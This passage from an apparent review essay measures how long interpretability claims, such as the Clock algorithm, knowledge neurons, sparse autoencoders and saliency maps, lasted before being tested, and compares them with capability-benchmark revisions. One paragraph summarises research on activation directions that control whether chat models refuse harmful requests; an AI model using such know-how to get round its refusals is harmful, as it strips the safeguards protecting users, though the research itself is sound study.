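The lag was five months, or ten if the claim dates from Nanda's August 2022 post. Zhong and colleagues qualified the claim. They agreed that ordinary transformers like the original one use the Clock algorithm, but contradicted the expectation that similar networks would learn it too.

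Two papers later disputed the conclusion that Zhong and colleagues had reached. In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm. That December, largely the same group went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the neurons that work at a single frequency in the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, which is the shape that averaging produces, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. They found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not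 occur naturally.

This second revision took 30 months. The shared disc is good evidence that both networks start with something close to averaging, but it doesn't by itself explain why they differed so much in gradient symmetricity. Part of the disagreement is about how much two computations must differ to count as separate algorithms, which no measurement can settle.

### Multiplying permutations

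Five objects can be put in 120 orders, and applying two reorderings in a row has the same effect as a single reordering. In February 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda claimed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks trained to predict that single reordering use a generalized form of the Clock. In their account, a network stores each reordering, or permutation, as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with every possible answer. Their main evidence was that just two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in a network's scores.

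Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest family, where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. Most neurons instead seemed to test whether the result belonged to a set called a coset, such as all permutations that send 1 to 5. Such a neuron receives one number from each input permutation, for example 4 and −4, and the two cancel exactly when the result is in the set. Twenty-five such tests are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

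If a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from other values, as the coset account holds, the network should work better when it stops discarding negative sums. The matrix account does not predict this. When Stander and colleagues replaced each ReLU with an absolute value, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹².

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, which Lan and colleagues date to 2025, and argued that neither was complete. They turned explanations into computer programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. An explanation that leaves out something important should give a poor guarantee. The coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for all 100 new networks. Their own account, which combines features of both earlier ones, guaranteed at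 least 95% for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to try every input. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, and they may have been too pessimistic in turning the coset account into a proof, so its 0% guarantees do not refute it.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which they knew the coset account was wrong, and the results went in the same direction as before. Passing such interventions is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right, though failing them can show that it is wrong.

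### A board game and four claims about language models

In October 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues reported in *Emergent World Representations* that a transformer trained only on sequences of Othello moves represents the state of the board. A small non-linear network could read the state of each square from the activations, but a linear probe did badly, so they concluded that the representation was non-linear. In March 2023, Nanda showed in a blog post that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both players, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. To recover the disc's colour, a probe has to combine its owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The revision took five months and strengthened the main claim, because it showed that a simpler probe could recover the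 board state.

The claim about knowledge neurons took much longer to be qualified, at 37 months. In April 2021, Dai, Dong and colleagues, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used a version of integrated gradients to find individual neurons that seemed to express particular facts in the language model BERT. Suppressing or amplifying these neurons changed the probability of the right answer. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (May 2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues found that the same kind of procedure also picks out neurons for grammatical patterns, such as agreement between a noun and the word before it. They called the original thesis an oversimplification at best. The lag would be ten months if the poor result for knowledge neurons in the February 2022 comparison by Meng and colleagues counts as the first test, but that experiment tested an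 editing method more than the claim about what the neurons store.

In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the describe-and-predict scores that researchers later used for sparse autoencoder latents. Four months later, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the best-scoring descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether each neuron was active on the texts its description covered and inactive on others, and whether changing its activity affected how the model used the concept. Even high-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. Bills and colleagues had already said that most of their descriptions scored poorly, so the new result mainly affected the minority that had scored well.

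Circuit faithfulness scores measure how well a small part of a model reproduces the behaviour of the whole. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (November 2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified a circuit of attention heads for the task with John and Mary in the smallest GPT-2 model. They replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. In July 2024, 20 months later, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such scores depend heavily on seemingly minor choices, such as whether researchers remove whole components or only the connections between them, and whether they substitute averages or activations from another text. A score therefore partly reflects the researcher's method. Other experiments support the existence of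 the heads that copy names, so this finding doesn't cast doubt on them.

The most recent of the seven claims is that refusal depends on a single direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024), reported that one direction in the activations of several chat models largely controls whether they decline harmful requests. Eight months later, in February 2025, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues reported in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that several directions can do so. They also looked for directions that stay independent when a researcher intervenes on them, because finding directions at right angles would not have been enough, as the argument over the 20 directions of contrast-consistent search shows. Their result revises the claim that there is only one such direction, but the original direction still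 has its effect.

### Later qualifications and an observation that held

Newer work on the same small arithmetic problems removed an apparent difference between addition and multiplication. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular addition often rely on a few frequencies, but that following learning in multiplication required a different measure. Other work that year derived solutions for multiplication that used every frequency, which made its algorithm seem less interpretable. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from June 2026, the difference was an artefact of listing the numbers in the wrong order.

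The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, the second and third powers, a network can add their exponents and look up the fifth power, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. This turns multiplication into addition on a circle where the numbers are arranged in the order of the powers. A wave that is smooth in that order looks jagged in numerical order, so it seems to need many frequencies. The correction took about two years.

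Two criticisms of sparse autoencoders from January 2025 have also been qualified. The AxBench result on steering was qualified after 16 months, and Heap and colleagues narrowed their own claim about transformers with random weights.

Some observations have lasted better than the explanations built on them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle in modular addition as a robust regularity and cites studies from 2022 onwards. The circle is not universal, however. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met a strict criterion for circular embeddings, and the share was lower in deeper networks.

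The work on permutations produced a clearer success. In February 2023, Chughtai and colleagues observed that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, a basic family of matrices. Stander and colleagues saw the same concentration but attributed it to cosets. Twenty months after the original claim, Wu and colleagues found this concentration in every network they examined, including those they could not otherwise explain.

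## The intervals compared, and whether interpretability is slower

Sixteen interpretability claims have dates clear enough to compare. As before, the lag runs from the claim to the first direct test. The last column gives the lags under other defensible dates. A dash means that no such event or alternative is known.

| Claim | Claim date | First warning | First direct test | First reply to the test | Lag in months | Other lags |
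|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients explain image labels | Dec 2013 | – | May 2016 | – | 29 | – |
| Guided backpropagation does so | Dec 2014 | Oct 2016 | By June 2018 | June 2021 | 42 | 20, 46 |
| Integrated gradients do so | March 2017 | Oct 2017 | By June 2018 | June 2018 | 15 | 19, 69 |
| Attention weights explain outputs | Sept 2014 | June 2017 | Feb 2019 | Aug 2019 | 53 | 26 |
| Knowledge neurons express facts | April 2021 | Feb 2022 | May 2024 | – | 37 | 10 |
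| Causal tracing shows where to edit | Feb 2022 | – | Jan 2023 | 2024 | 11 | 3 |
| Othello model's board state is non-linear | Oct 2022 | – | March 2023 | – | 5 | – |
| Scores show a circuit is faithful | Nov 2022 | – | July 2024 | – | 20 | – |
| Contrast-consistent search finds knowledge | Dec 2022 | Dec 2022 | March 2023 | In comments on the test | 3 | 7, 12 |
| Networks add with the Clock | Jan 2023 | – | June 2023 | May 2025 | 5 | 10 |
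| Networks multiply matrices to combine permutations | Feb 2023 | – | Dec 2023 | Oct 2024 | 10 | – |
| GPT-4's descriptions explain neurons | May 2023 | May 2023 | Sept 2023 | – | 4 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents are the model's features | Sept 2023 | Dec 2022 | Sept 2024 | – | 12 | 21 |
| SAEs will be useful in practice | Sept 2023 | April 2024 | Oct 2024 | March 2025 | 13 | 16 to 18 |
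| One direction controls refusal | June 2024 | – | Feb 2025 | – | 8 | – |
| SAE probes detect misuse better | Oct 2024 | – | Feb 2025 | – | 4 | – |

Nine of the sixteen claims were contradicted by a test within a year, and the median lag is 11.5 months. Only four claims have lags of more than two years, and all four date from 2021 or earlier.

The rows are not independent. One workshop paper tested both guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, and three rows concern SAEs. Some researchers also appear in several rows. Nanda, for example, helped make the claims about addition and permutations and helped test those about Othello and SAE probes.

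The dates are less exact in another case, described by Chaszczewicz. GNNExplainer is a 2019 method for explaining networks that process graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. Its inventors tested it on random graphs containing a planted pattern. About two years later, Faber and colleagues objected that a trivial rule, such as picking a node's nearest neighbours, might also score well on such graphs. Later comparisons differed on which method was best.

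Direct tests did not always settle whether a finding held. Nobody seems to have answered the experiments against guided backpropagation for 36 months, almost as long as the original claim had stood. The reply to the test of attention took six months. The AxBench result on steering with SAEs, itself a criticism, stood for 16 months before other researchers qualified it.

### How the choice of dates changes the lags

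The lag for guided backpropagation is between 20 and 46 months, depending on when its use as an explanation began and which paper counts as the test. It is 22 months if counted from December 2014 to the first warning.

The interval for attention drops from 53 months to 26 if it is measured from the explicit statement of December 2016, and to six if it also ends at the first warning. Neither starting date is ideal, but 26 months is probably closer to how long people had held the view that the experiments tested, because by 2016 other researchers were presenting attention as a way to interpret classifiers.

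The lag for integrated gradients depends on which version of the claim is at issue. The randomization test came within 15 months, but a more damaging result took 69 months. That result, cited by Chaszczewicz, is a December 2022 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues. It applies to any method that treats sums of models consistently and produces scores that add up to the change in output, as integrated gradients do. The proof shows that users of such a method cannot in general do better than random guessing at tasks such as recognizing that a model relies on a spurious cue.

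These choices change the median lag less than the extremes. The median is 10 months using the shortest lag for every claim and 15 months using the longest, but the longest lag in the table could be anywhere from 29 to 69 months. Citing one famous case to show that interpretability is slow therefore relies on the kind of figure that these choices change most.

### Claims that nobody has contradicted

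The table includes only claims that somebody has contradicted or narrowed. Suppose researchers make ten claims and follow each for five years. Three are contradicted, after 6, 12 and 18 months, and the other seven are not. A table of revisions would show an average lag of 12 months, although most of the claims had gone at least 60 months without being contradicted. If two more are then contradicted, after 72 and 84 months, the average rises to 38.4 months.

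Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can handle this. A patient who is still alive when a study ends is "right-censored", meaning that we know only the minimum time they survived. In the example, seven of ten claims are censored at 60 months because they had not been revised by then. The median time to revision must therefore be longer than 60 months, which is five times the average in the table of revisions.

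Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, applied this approach to machine learning, but measured the time to reproduce a paper's results rather than the time to revise them. He had tried to reproduce 255 papers from their descriptions and succeeded with 162, and he could recover start and end dates for 90 of those. These took 218.8 days on average, with a median of 53.5, and a few took years. He treated the failures as censored because more work might still have succeeded. He made all the attempts himself, often with interruptions, so the figures are rough. They also exclude the time before anyone begins a check, which the interpretability lags include.

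The same analysis of interpretability claims would require a list that includes those that still stand, and nobody seems to have compiled one. Some claims have not been revised because they held up when tested, as Grad-CAM did in the randomization tests of 2018. But a lack of challenges is weak evidence that a result is sound. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked 49 papers on predicting software defects for simple arithmetical and statistical mistakes and found demonstrable errors in 22.

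Publication habits may also make the recorded lags too short. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes the "Proteus phenomenon" in science, in which a first study reports an extreme effect, a second soon strongly contradicts it, and later results fall in between. One suggested reason is that journals may prefer a strong contradiction to a replication or an inconclusive result. If the same is true of machine learning, dramatic early refutations are more likely to have been published than slow, partial ones.

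### Recent claims have had less time to fail

The five claims made before 2022 have a median lag of 37 months, and the eleven made since then have a median of eight. This difference does not necessarily mean that the field now checks its work more than four times as fast.

Part of this difference would appear even if claims took just as long to fail as before. Suppose that, among each year's claims that eventually fail, a third fail after 12 months, a third after 36 and a third after 60. By October 2026, all the failures among claims from October 2016 are known, and their average lag is 36 months. For claims from October 2022, only the failures at 12 and 36 months have happened, so the average is 24 months. For claims from October 2024, the average is 12 months, two-thirds lower than for the 2016 claims.

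Studies of retractions run into the same problem. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) examined 2,047 retracted articles, mostly from biomedicine. Articles published up to 2002 took an average of 49.82 months to be retracted, and later ones took 23.82 months. When the same articles are grouped by year of retraction instead, the average rises from 29.60 months for retractions up to 2002 to 33.81 months for later ones. This grouping has the opposite bias, because the earliest retracted article in the database was published in 1973, so the first retractions could not have had long delays.

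*Retractions in cancer research* gives a more extreme example. The average delay was almost 24 years for papers published before 1995, 7.3 years for those published from 1995 to 2004, and 2.3 years for those published from 2005 to 2014. Papers in the last group were too recent to have had a 24-year delay by the time of the survey.

Steen and colleagues estimated how many retractions were still to come. If $n$ articles from one year have been retracted so far, and $\pi$ is the share of eventual retractions that normally happen by that age, the expected total is

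$$N = \frac{n}{\pi}$$

Of the articles published in 2010, 151 had been retracted. The share of eventual retractions that occur within three years was estimated at 0.6841, so the expected total was 151/0.6841, or about 221. This calculation assumes that delays follow the same pattern as before, so it can't show whether correction has become faster. For interpretability claims, there is no reliable estimate of the corresponding share, $\pi$.

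By October 2026, only a claim made by May 2022 could show a lag as long as the 53 months for attention. Of the eleven recent claims among the sixteen, only causal tracing is that old. All eleven have had at least two years to be tested, and each was tested within 20 months, whereas only one of the five older claims was tested that soon. This is not good evidence that checking has become faster, because the eleven are not a fair sample of recent claims. They leave out any prominent claim from 2023 that nobody has yet tested, which would be one of the slow cases.

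### Claims about what AI systems can do

Checking whether interpretability claims survive longer than other claims about AI requires a comparison, and claims about capabilities are the obvious choice. Four recent capability claims have fairly clear dates.

| Claim | Claim date | Revision | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some abilities appear abruptly in larger models | June 2022 | April 2023 | 10 |
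| SWE-bench Verified is a sound test of coding | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 |
| FrontierMath's problems are sound | November 2024 | June 2026 | 19 |
| SWE-bench Pro is a suitable replacement for SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 |

Wei and colleagues made the first of these claims in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Ten months later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. The score is then $p^{10}$. As $p$ improves from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so a steady improvement looks like a sudden new ability.

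The other three claims are about benchmarks. OpenAI helped select the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and later found in its own audit that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation after five months. In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. Other people may have found some of these faults earlier, so the intervals for the benchmarks are upper limits.

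The four capability claims lasted a median of 14 months before they were revised or qualified, compared with eight months for the interpretability claims made since 2022. Four cases are too few to show that capability claims last longer, and both groups were chosen because their claims were later revised or qualified. But these cases don't support the idea that interpretability claims take longer to be revised.

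The older record also gives no sign that interpretability is slower. Some claims of progress in deep reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, went largely untested in the same years as saliency maps and attention weights. In a 2021 study cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent publications from up to six years earlier and concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements people had claimed. Six years is longer than any main lag in the table of interpretability claims.

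Schaeffer and colleagues list other contested results in machine learning, mostly dated only by year. An award-winning 2022 paper on training private models was rebutted the same year. A formula in a 2020 OpenAI paper, for how far choosing the best of several answers moves a model from its usual behaviour, was shown about four years later to be only an upper bound. A 2018 claim that networks trained to keep track of their position naturally develop representations like those in the mammalian brain was contested in 2022. That claim is about a network's internals, so it could equally count as interpretability. The list is no more random than the others, because Schaeffer and colleagues compiled it to argue for a conference track for critiques, and several of them had written some of the critiques.

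Errors in capability measurements can also go unnoticed because nobody looks for them. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports faults in HAL, a leaderboard that compares AI agents. One doubled the cost of some entries but not others. Another produced a 13-point gap between two scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools, and the gap closed when every attempt was graded. In another case, regrading lowered a score from 0.99 to 0.17. None of the faults changed which generation of models was stronger. But according to the paper, rerunning the released code only reproduces such errors, and a system that relies on volunteers to rebuild the whole calculation will find few of them.

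Capability claims can also become outdated without being wrong, because newer models replace the ones tested. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. In 35 of them, at least one of the tested model families already had a successor, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on one. Iacono chose the studies by hand and wrote the paper in two days with heavy use of ChatGPT, so the numbers describe only this collection. They still suggest one reason capability claims may seem short-lived. People may stop citing an old model's score even if it remains correct, whereas researchers can apply a method such as integrated gradients to each new model, which keeps the original claim in use.

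### Studies that include the survivors

There appears to be no systematic study of how long machine learning claims last before someone refutes them. Schaeffer and colleagues say that peer-reviewed evidence on critiques after publication is scarce. Medicine has better data because some researchers took a set of findings and checked what later happened to each.

Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, examined 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999. In 2000, 285 of them (60%) were still considered true. Clough, in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, reports that a panel of experts made the judgements and that the estimated half-life was 45 years. That half-life cannot be compared with a lag of 11 months, because it covers all the conclusions, including the many that were never overturned, and relies on expert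 opinion long afterwards instead of the date of a first contrary experiment.

*Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care* (Niven, McCormick and colleagues, 2018) is closer to the kind of study that interpretability lacks. Niven and colleagues identified 158 treatments and procedures that had been tested in randomized trials in intensive care. Only 66, or 42%, had ever had a comparable second trial. More than half of those second attempts disagreed with the original, and the average effect on the main outcome fell from 16.0 percentage points to 8.4. The most common outcome was that nobody had tried again, which a list of the failures alone would not have shown.

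Even with a fair sample, the comparison would have to separate serious errors from small ones. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* found that corrections of severe mistakes in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* took an average of 468 days, compared with 186 for mild ones, though both varied widely. The sixteen interpretability revisions include both kinds. The one on Othello strengthened the main finding, while the one on causal tracing removed the reason for using that method to choose where to edit a particular fact.

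Hand-picked cases can show that one interpretability claim may go more than two years without a direct test, as guided backpropagation did on most ways of counting, while another is tested within three months. They cannot show how long testing typically takes, whether it has become faster, or whether interpretability is slower or faster than capabilities research. Answering those questions would take something like the intensive-care study. It would cover every interpretability paper from a few conferences, selected before anyone checked what became of its claims, and capability papers from the same years, and would record whether and when somebody tested each main claim.

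## Why checks came late in some cases and early in others

The sixteen lags range from 3 to 53 months. People who write about interpretability's problems have offered at least nine reasons why a doubtful claim can last, but some of these explain how researchers made a mistake rather than why nobody caught it for years.

### Nothing to check against

The most basic reason checks came late is that nobody has the right answers to compare findings against. Kantamneni and colleagues note that work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) therefore relied largely on substitute measures. Without known answers, errors can go unnoticed. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor and got plausible results that missed how the chip works. They could tell only because engineers had designed the chip, so its workings were already known.

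Nobody designed the computations inside a language model, so conflicting accounts of them can coexist. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares 7,561 versions of one circuit analysis. All of them examined the same model and task, and they differed only in choices a researcher could defend. Of these versions, 47.9% placed the behaviour in early layers and 43.6% placed it in late layers. Two versions picked at random disagreed about the layers or the size of the circuit 73% of the time. A researcher who ran only one version would not have known that another contradicted it.

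Checks came quickly in some cases where the right answers were known. The claims about Othello and modular addition lasted five months, and the one about permutations lasted ten. Known answers were also available for GNNExplainer, but about two years passed before anyone objected. The 2018 tests of saliency maps didn't need known answers, because anyone can scramble a network's weights and see whether the map changes, even if they know little about the network.

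Some checks also came late because the explanations looked right. Adebayo and colleagues observed that visual appeal had often guided the design of saliency methods, and that judging maps only by eye can mislead. An ornithologist who sees a map highlight a heron's neck, as expected, has no reason to ask for an experiment. Pictures can also raise doubts. Koehn and Knowles saw attention weights that seemed to be off by one position, but 20 months passed between their paper and the first direct test of attention.

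### Scores, baselines and users

SAE researchers mostly measured progress by how well an SAE rebuilds activations. That score can improve for years without anyone learning whether the latents are useful. But numerical scores are easier to challenge than pictures. Heap and colleagues only had to compute the usual readability score for a trained transformer and a random one to show that it didn't distinguish between them.

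Missing baselines have a similar effect, and can make a result look stronger than it is. Barez and colleagues complain that many methods still lack an adequate comparison with simple alternatives, such as random activations or single neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of three earlier studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task. Each examined a single example in detail, and the baselines varied in rigour. A missing baseline does not prevent a quick check, though. Roger pointed out within three months that contrast-consistent search lacked a good one.

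The lack of users may matter more. If no product gets worse when an explanation is wrong, only other researchers have a reason to test it. An engineer who relies on a wrong formula for a beam's strength finds out when the beam breaks, but few people depend on interpretability findings in this way. Lan and colleagues write that many findings go unused in fields such as medicine because nobody can certify that they are valid. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and cites Orgad and colleagues for the view that few findings have led to concrete improvements in performance.

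Users do not always notice problems, though. The 2018 system for finding shadows in ultrasound images could have worked well even if its saliency maps hardly depended on what the network had learned. Many people had a stake in SWE-bench Verified, but 18 months passed before OpenAI published its audit of the faulty tests.

### Claims that outrun their methods

A claim can also last because it goes beyond what its test could show, in which case repeating the test will not expose the problem. In February, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They used a ladder of causal questions associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Take a chat model that refuses some requests:

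- Association: a probe can predict from the model's activations whether it will refuse.
- Intervention: changing those activations changes how often it refuses across a set of prompts.
- Counterfactual: for one particular prompt, which the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher rung.

The study covered 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, rated each claim under human oversight. It gave one number from 1 to 3 for the rung that the method reached and another for the rung that the wording implied. The overclaim is the difference, if positive:

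$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung})$$

Probing counts as rung 1, and activation patching and causal tracing count as rung 2. The wording counts as rung 3 if a paper says that a component "encodes" or "stores" something, or calls its finding "the circuit". A paper that uses causal tracing to conclude that a layer stores a fact has a gap of one rung. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, including 23 with a gap of two rungs. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the gaps.

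The result depends heavily on the rater. When seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, rated the same claims from identical instructions, their overclaim rates ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 41.9%, 11.6 points lower than before. All seven models agreed on which rung a claim's wording belonged to for only about a third of the claims. People checked the ratings of about 25 claims. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share biases because they were trained on the same literature.

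The rating rules also affect whether a paper has a gap. They put "encodes" on the top rung and did not lower a claim's rung for a hedge such as "may encode". But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association, so by that checklist a probing paper that uses the word has no gap. One paper used as a worked example for the raters had a gap even though several groups had replicated its findings.

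These ratings are fair evidence that interpretability papers often use words that readers could take too strongly. They are not evidence that half the findings are false, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing them that way. They also don't show that overclaiming delays correction. The study recorded whether anyone had replicated the claims, but the code that compares replication with the gaps is turned off in the analysis script.

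In May, Lin and Liu (2026) reported a second audit in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They checked whether papers state the assumptions needed for their evidence to support a causal claim, such as that patching does not open a dormant pathway. None of ten papers had a section on this. In a larger sample of 30, two raters judged whether papers presented a score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as causal evidence without stating such assumptions. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 such papers, depending on how they resolved the raters' disagreements. They also report that none of the 30 had a section on assumptions, but the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found one in the main text.

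### Loose words, cost and unpublished failures

Some terms are so vague that a claim's meaning can change under criticism. Joshi and colleagues point out that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers. In the attention dispute, the two sides could agree on much of the evidence and still disagree about whether attention was an "explanation". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes Leavitt and Morcos's earlier argument that attention heat maps and similar pictures often serve as descriptive aids rather than testable claims. Causal and mechanistic work seems to meet their standard better, though its hypotheses are often only weakly or moderately falsifiable. The claim made for contrast-consistent search also used an imprecise term, "knowledge", but critics were testing it within three months.

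A lack of resources seems like a weak explanation for most of the delays. Lan and colleagues write that this kind of research needs fewer resources than other fields. In the published reviews of the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, one reviewer calls its tests easy to implement. Another notes that researchers had often randomized weights and labels before, and that only applying this to saliency maps was new. The technique and the means to apply it had therefore existed for some time.

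*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated checker that found that some published interpretability code lacked scripts for training and testing probes, and that a notebook file was invalid. Such faults make it harder to repeat a result, but most of the direct tests were new experiments, so access to a trained model or SAE was probably more important. AxBench and the study of 113 datasets both used Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, and appeared six and seven months after Google DeepMind released them. Outsiders had no such access to the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

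Few negative results are published. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. These were the unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues and a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger, who found that latents were worse than ordinary neurons at separating geographic facts. Published failures may also have been scarce because few people had looked for them.

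Critical papers can be slow to get through review. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019), which warned about saliency maps, was published at a conference 15 months after its first public version of October 2017. The delay probably mattered little, since anyone could read the preprint. Reviewers gave the 2018 paper on randomization tests a mixed reception. One rated it marginally below acceptance, mainly because it had too few measurements and too little discussion of its results. Another raised the score to 8 after the researchers added more methods and results on ImageNet. NeurIPS accepted the paper despite its negative result.

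### The slow and fast cases side by side

Comparing two slow cases with two fast ones helps to narrow down the reasons.

| | Guided backpropagation | Attention weights | Causal tracing | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag in months | 42 | 53 | 11 | 3 |
| Lag from the first explicit claim of the kind later tested | 20 | 26 | 11 | 3 |
| What critics could score | Whether the map changed | Whether the output changed | Whether an edit worked | Whether answers were right |
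| Networks in the tests | Image classifiers | Small text classifiers | GPT-J and GPT-2 XL | GPT-J and UnifiedQA |

If anything, the early checks took more computing than the late ones, so computing needs do not explain the delays. Checking causal tracing and contrast-consistent search meant running language models with billions of parameters, while shuffling the attention weights of a small classifier takes very little computing. Open code helped in the fast cases. Roger adapted the original code for contrast-consistent search, and Hase and colleagues used the original dataset and editing method. But saliency and attention methods were simple enough that others could have written the code themselves.

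The difference is partly due to when the claims were first made explicit. Mainly later users, rather than the inventors, presented guided backpropagation and attention weights as explanations of a classifier's decisions, whereas the original papers on causal tracing and contrast-consistent search stated the claims that critics later tested. Counting from the first explicit claim roughly halves the lags for guided backpropagation and attention weights, but they are still much longer than the three and 11 months for the other two methods.

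The claims that were checked early were also easier to score. Contrast-consistent search produced answers that Roger and others could compare with the labels. Causal tracing implied where edits should work, which could be tested by seeing whether an edit changed the model's answer. Film reviews also came with labels, but these only show whether the classifier was right, not whether the heat map gives the reasons for its prediction. This explanation fits the four cases well, but not knowledge neurons. That claim was explicit, concerned a public model, and predicted measurable changes in answers, yet the main lag was 37 months.

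The number of people looking for problems may be the best explanation. Doubts about saliency maps arrived close together. Ghorbani and colleagues raised theirs in October 2017. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency methods*, a workshop paper by Hooker, Adebayo and colleagues (2017) that also circulated with Kindermans as first author, followed. It showed that adding a constant to every input can change the maps many methods produce, even when the network's predictions stay the same. Adebayo then led the randomization tests of 2018. Their first version, public by June of that year, covered both guided backpropagation, then 42 months old, and integrated gradients, then 15 months old. Because the same tests checked both methods, the difference between their lags shows little about either one.

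Attention followed a similar pattern. Nobody published a direct test for more than four years, and then two independent groups did so within four months of each other. Five groups criticized contrast-consistent search within a year, probably in part because people worried about deception would care a great deal about a way to find out what a model believes. This explanation is partly circular, however, because interested people are hard to count except by the criticisms they published.

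Both claims that were checked late date from 2014, and both that were checked early date from 2022. Between those years, the field grew and researchers learned to ask for random baselines. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these changes from those of explicit claims or better scores. Overclaiming and missing baselines are unlikely to explain the late checks, because the cases checked early had them too.

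### What the record means

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott used the field's record to argue for spending less on it, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They call the returns "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work. Their examples include saliency maps and SAEs, along with some others:

- Feature visualizations, introduced in 2015, are artificial images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. They can be hard to recognize, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
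- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but in 2021 researchers found that the pattern disappeared on a different dataset.
- In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying components that Chinchilla used for one task, and a slight change in the task's format made those components less effective.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think this was to be expected. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following each molecule, and a model whose weights fill terabytes is unlikely to have an accurate explanation that fits in a paragraph. A short explanation would leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are. They prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop and which studies and controls patterns of activity across many neurons.

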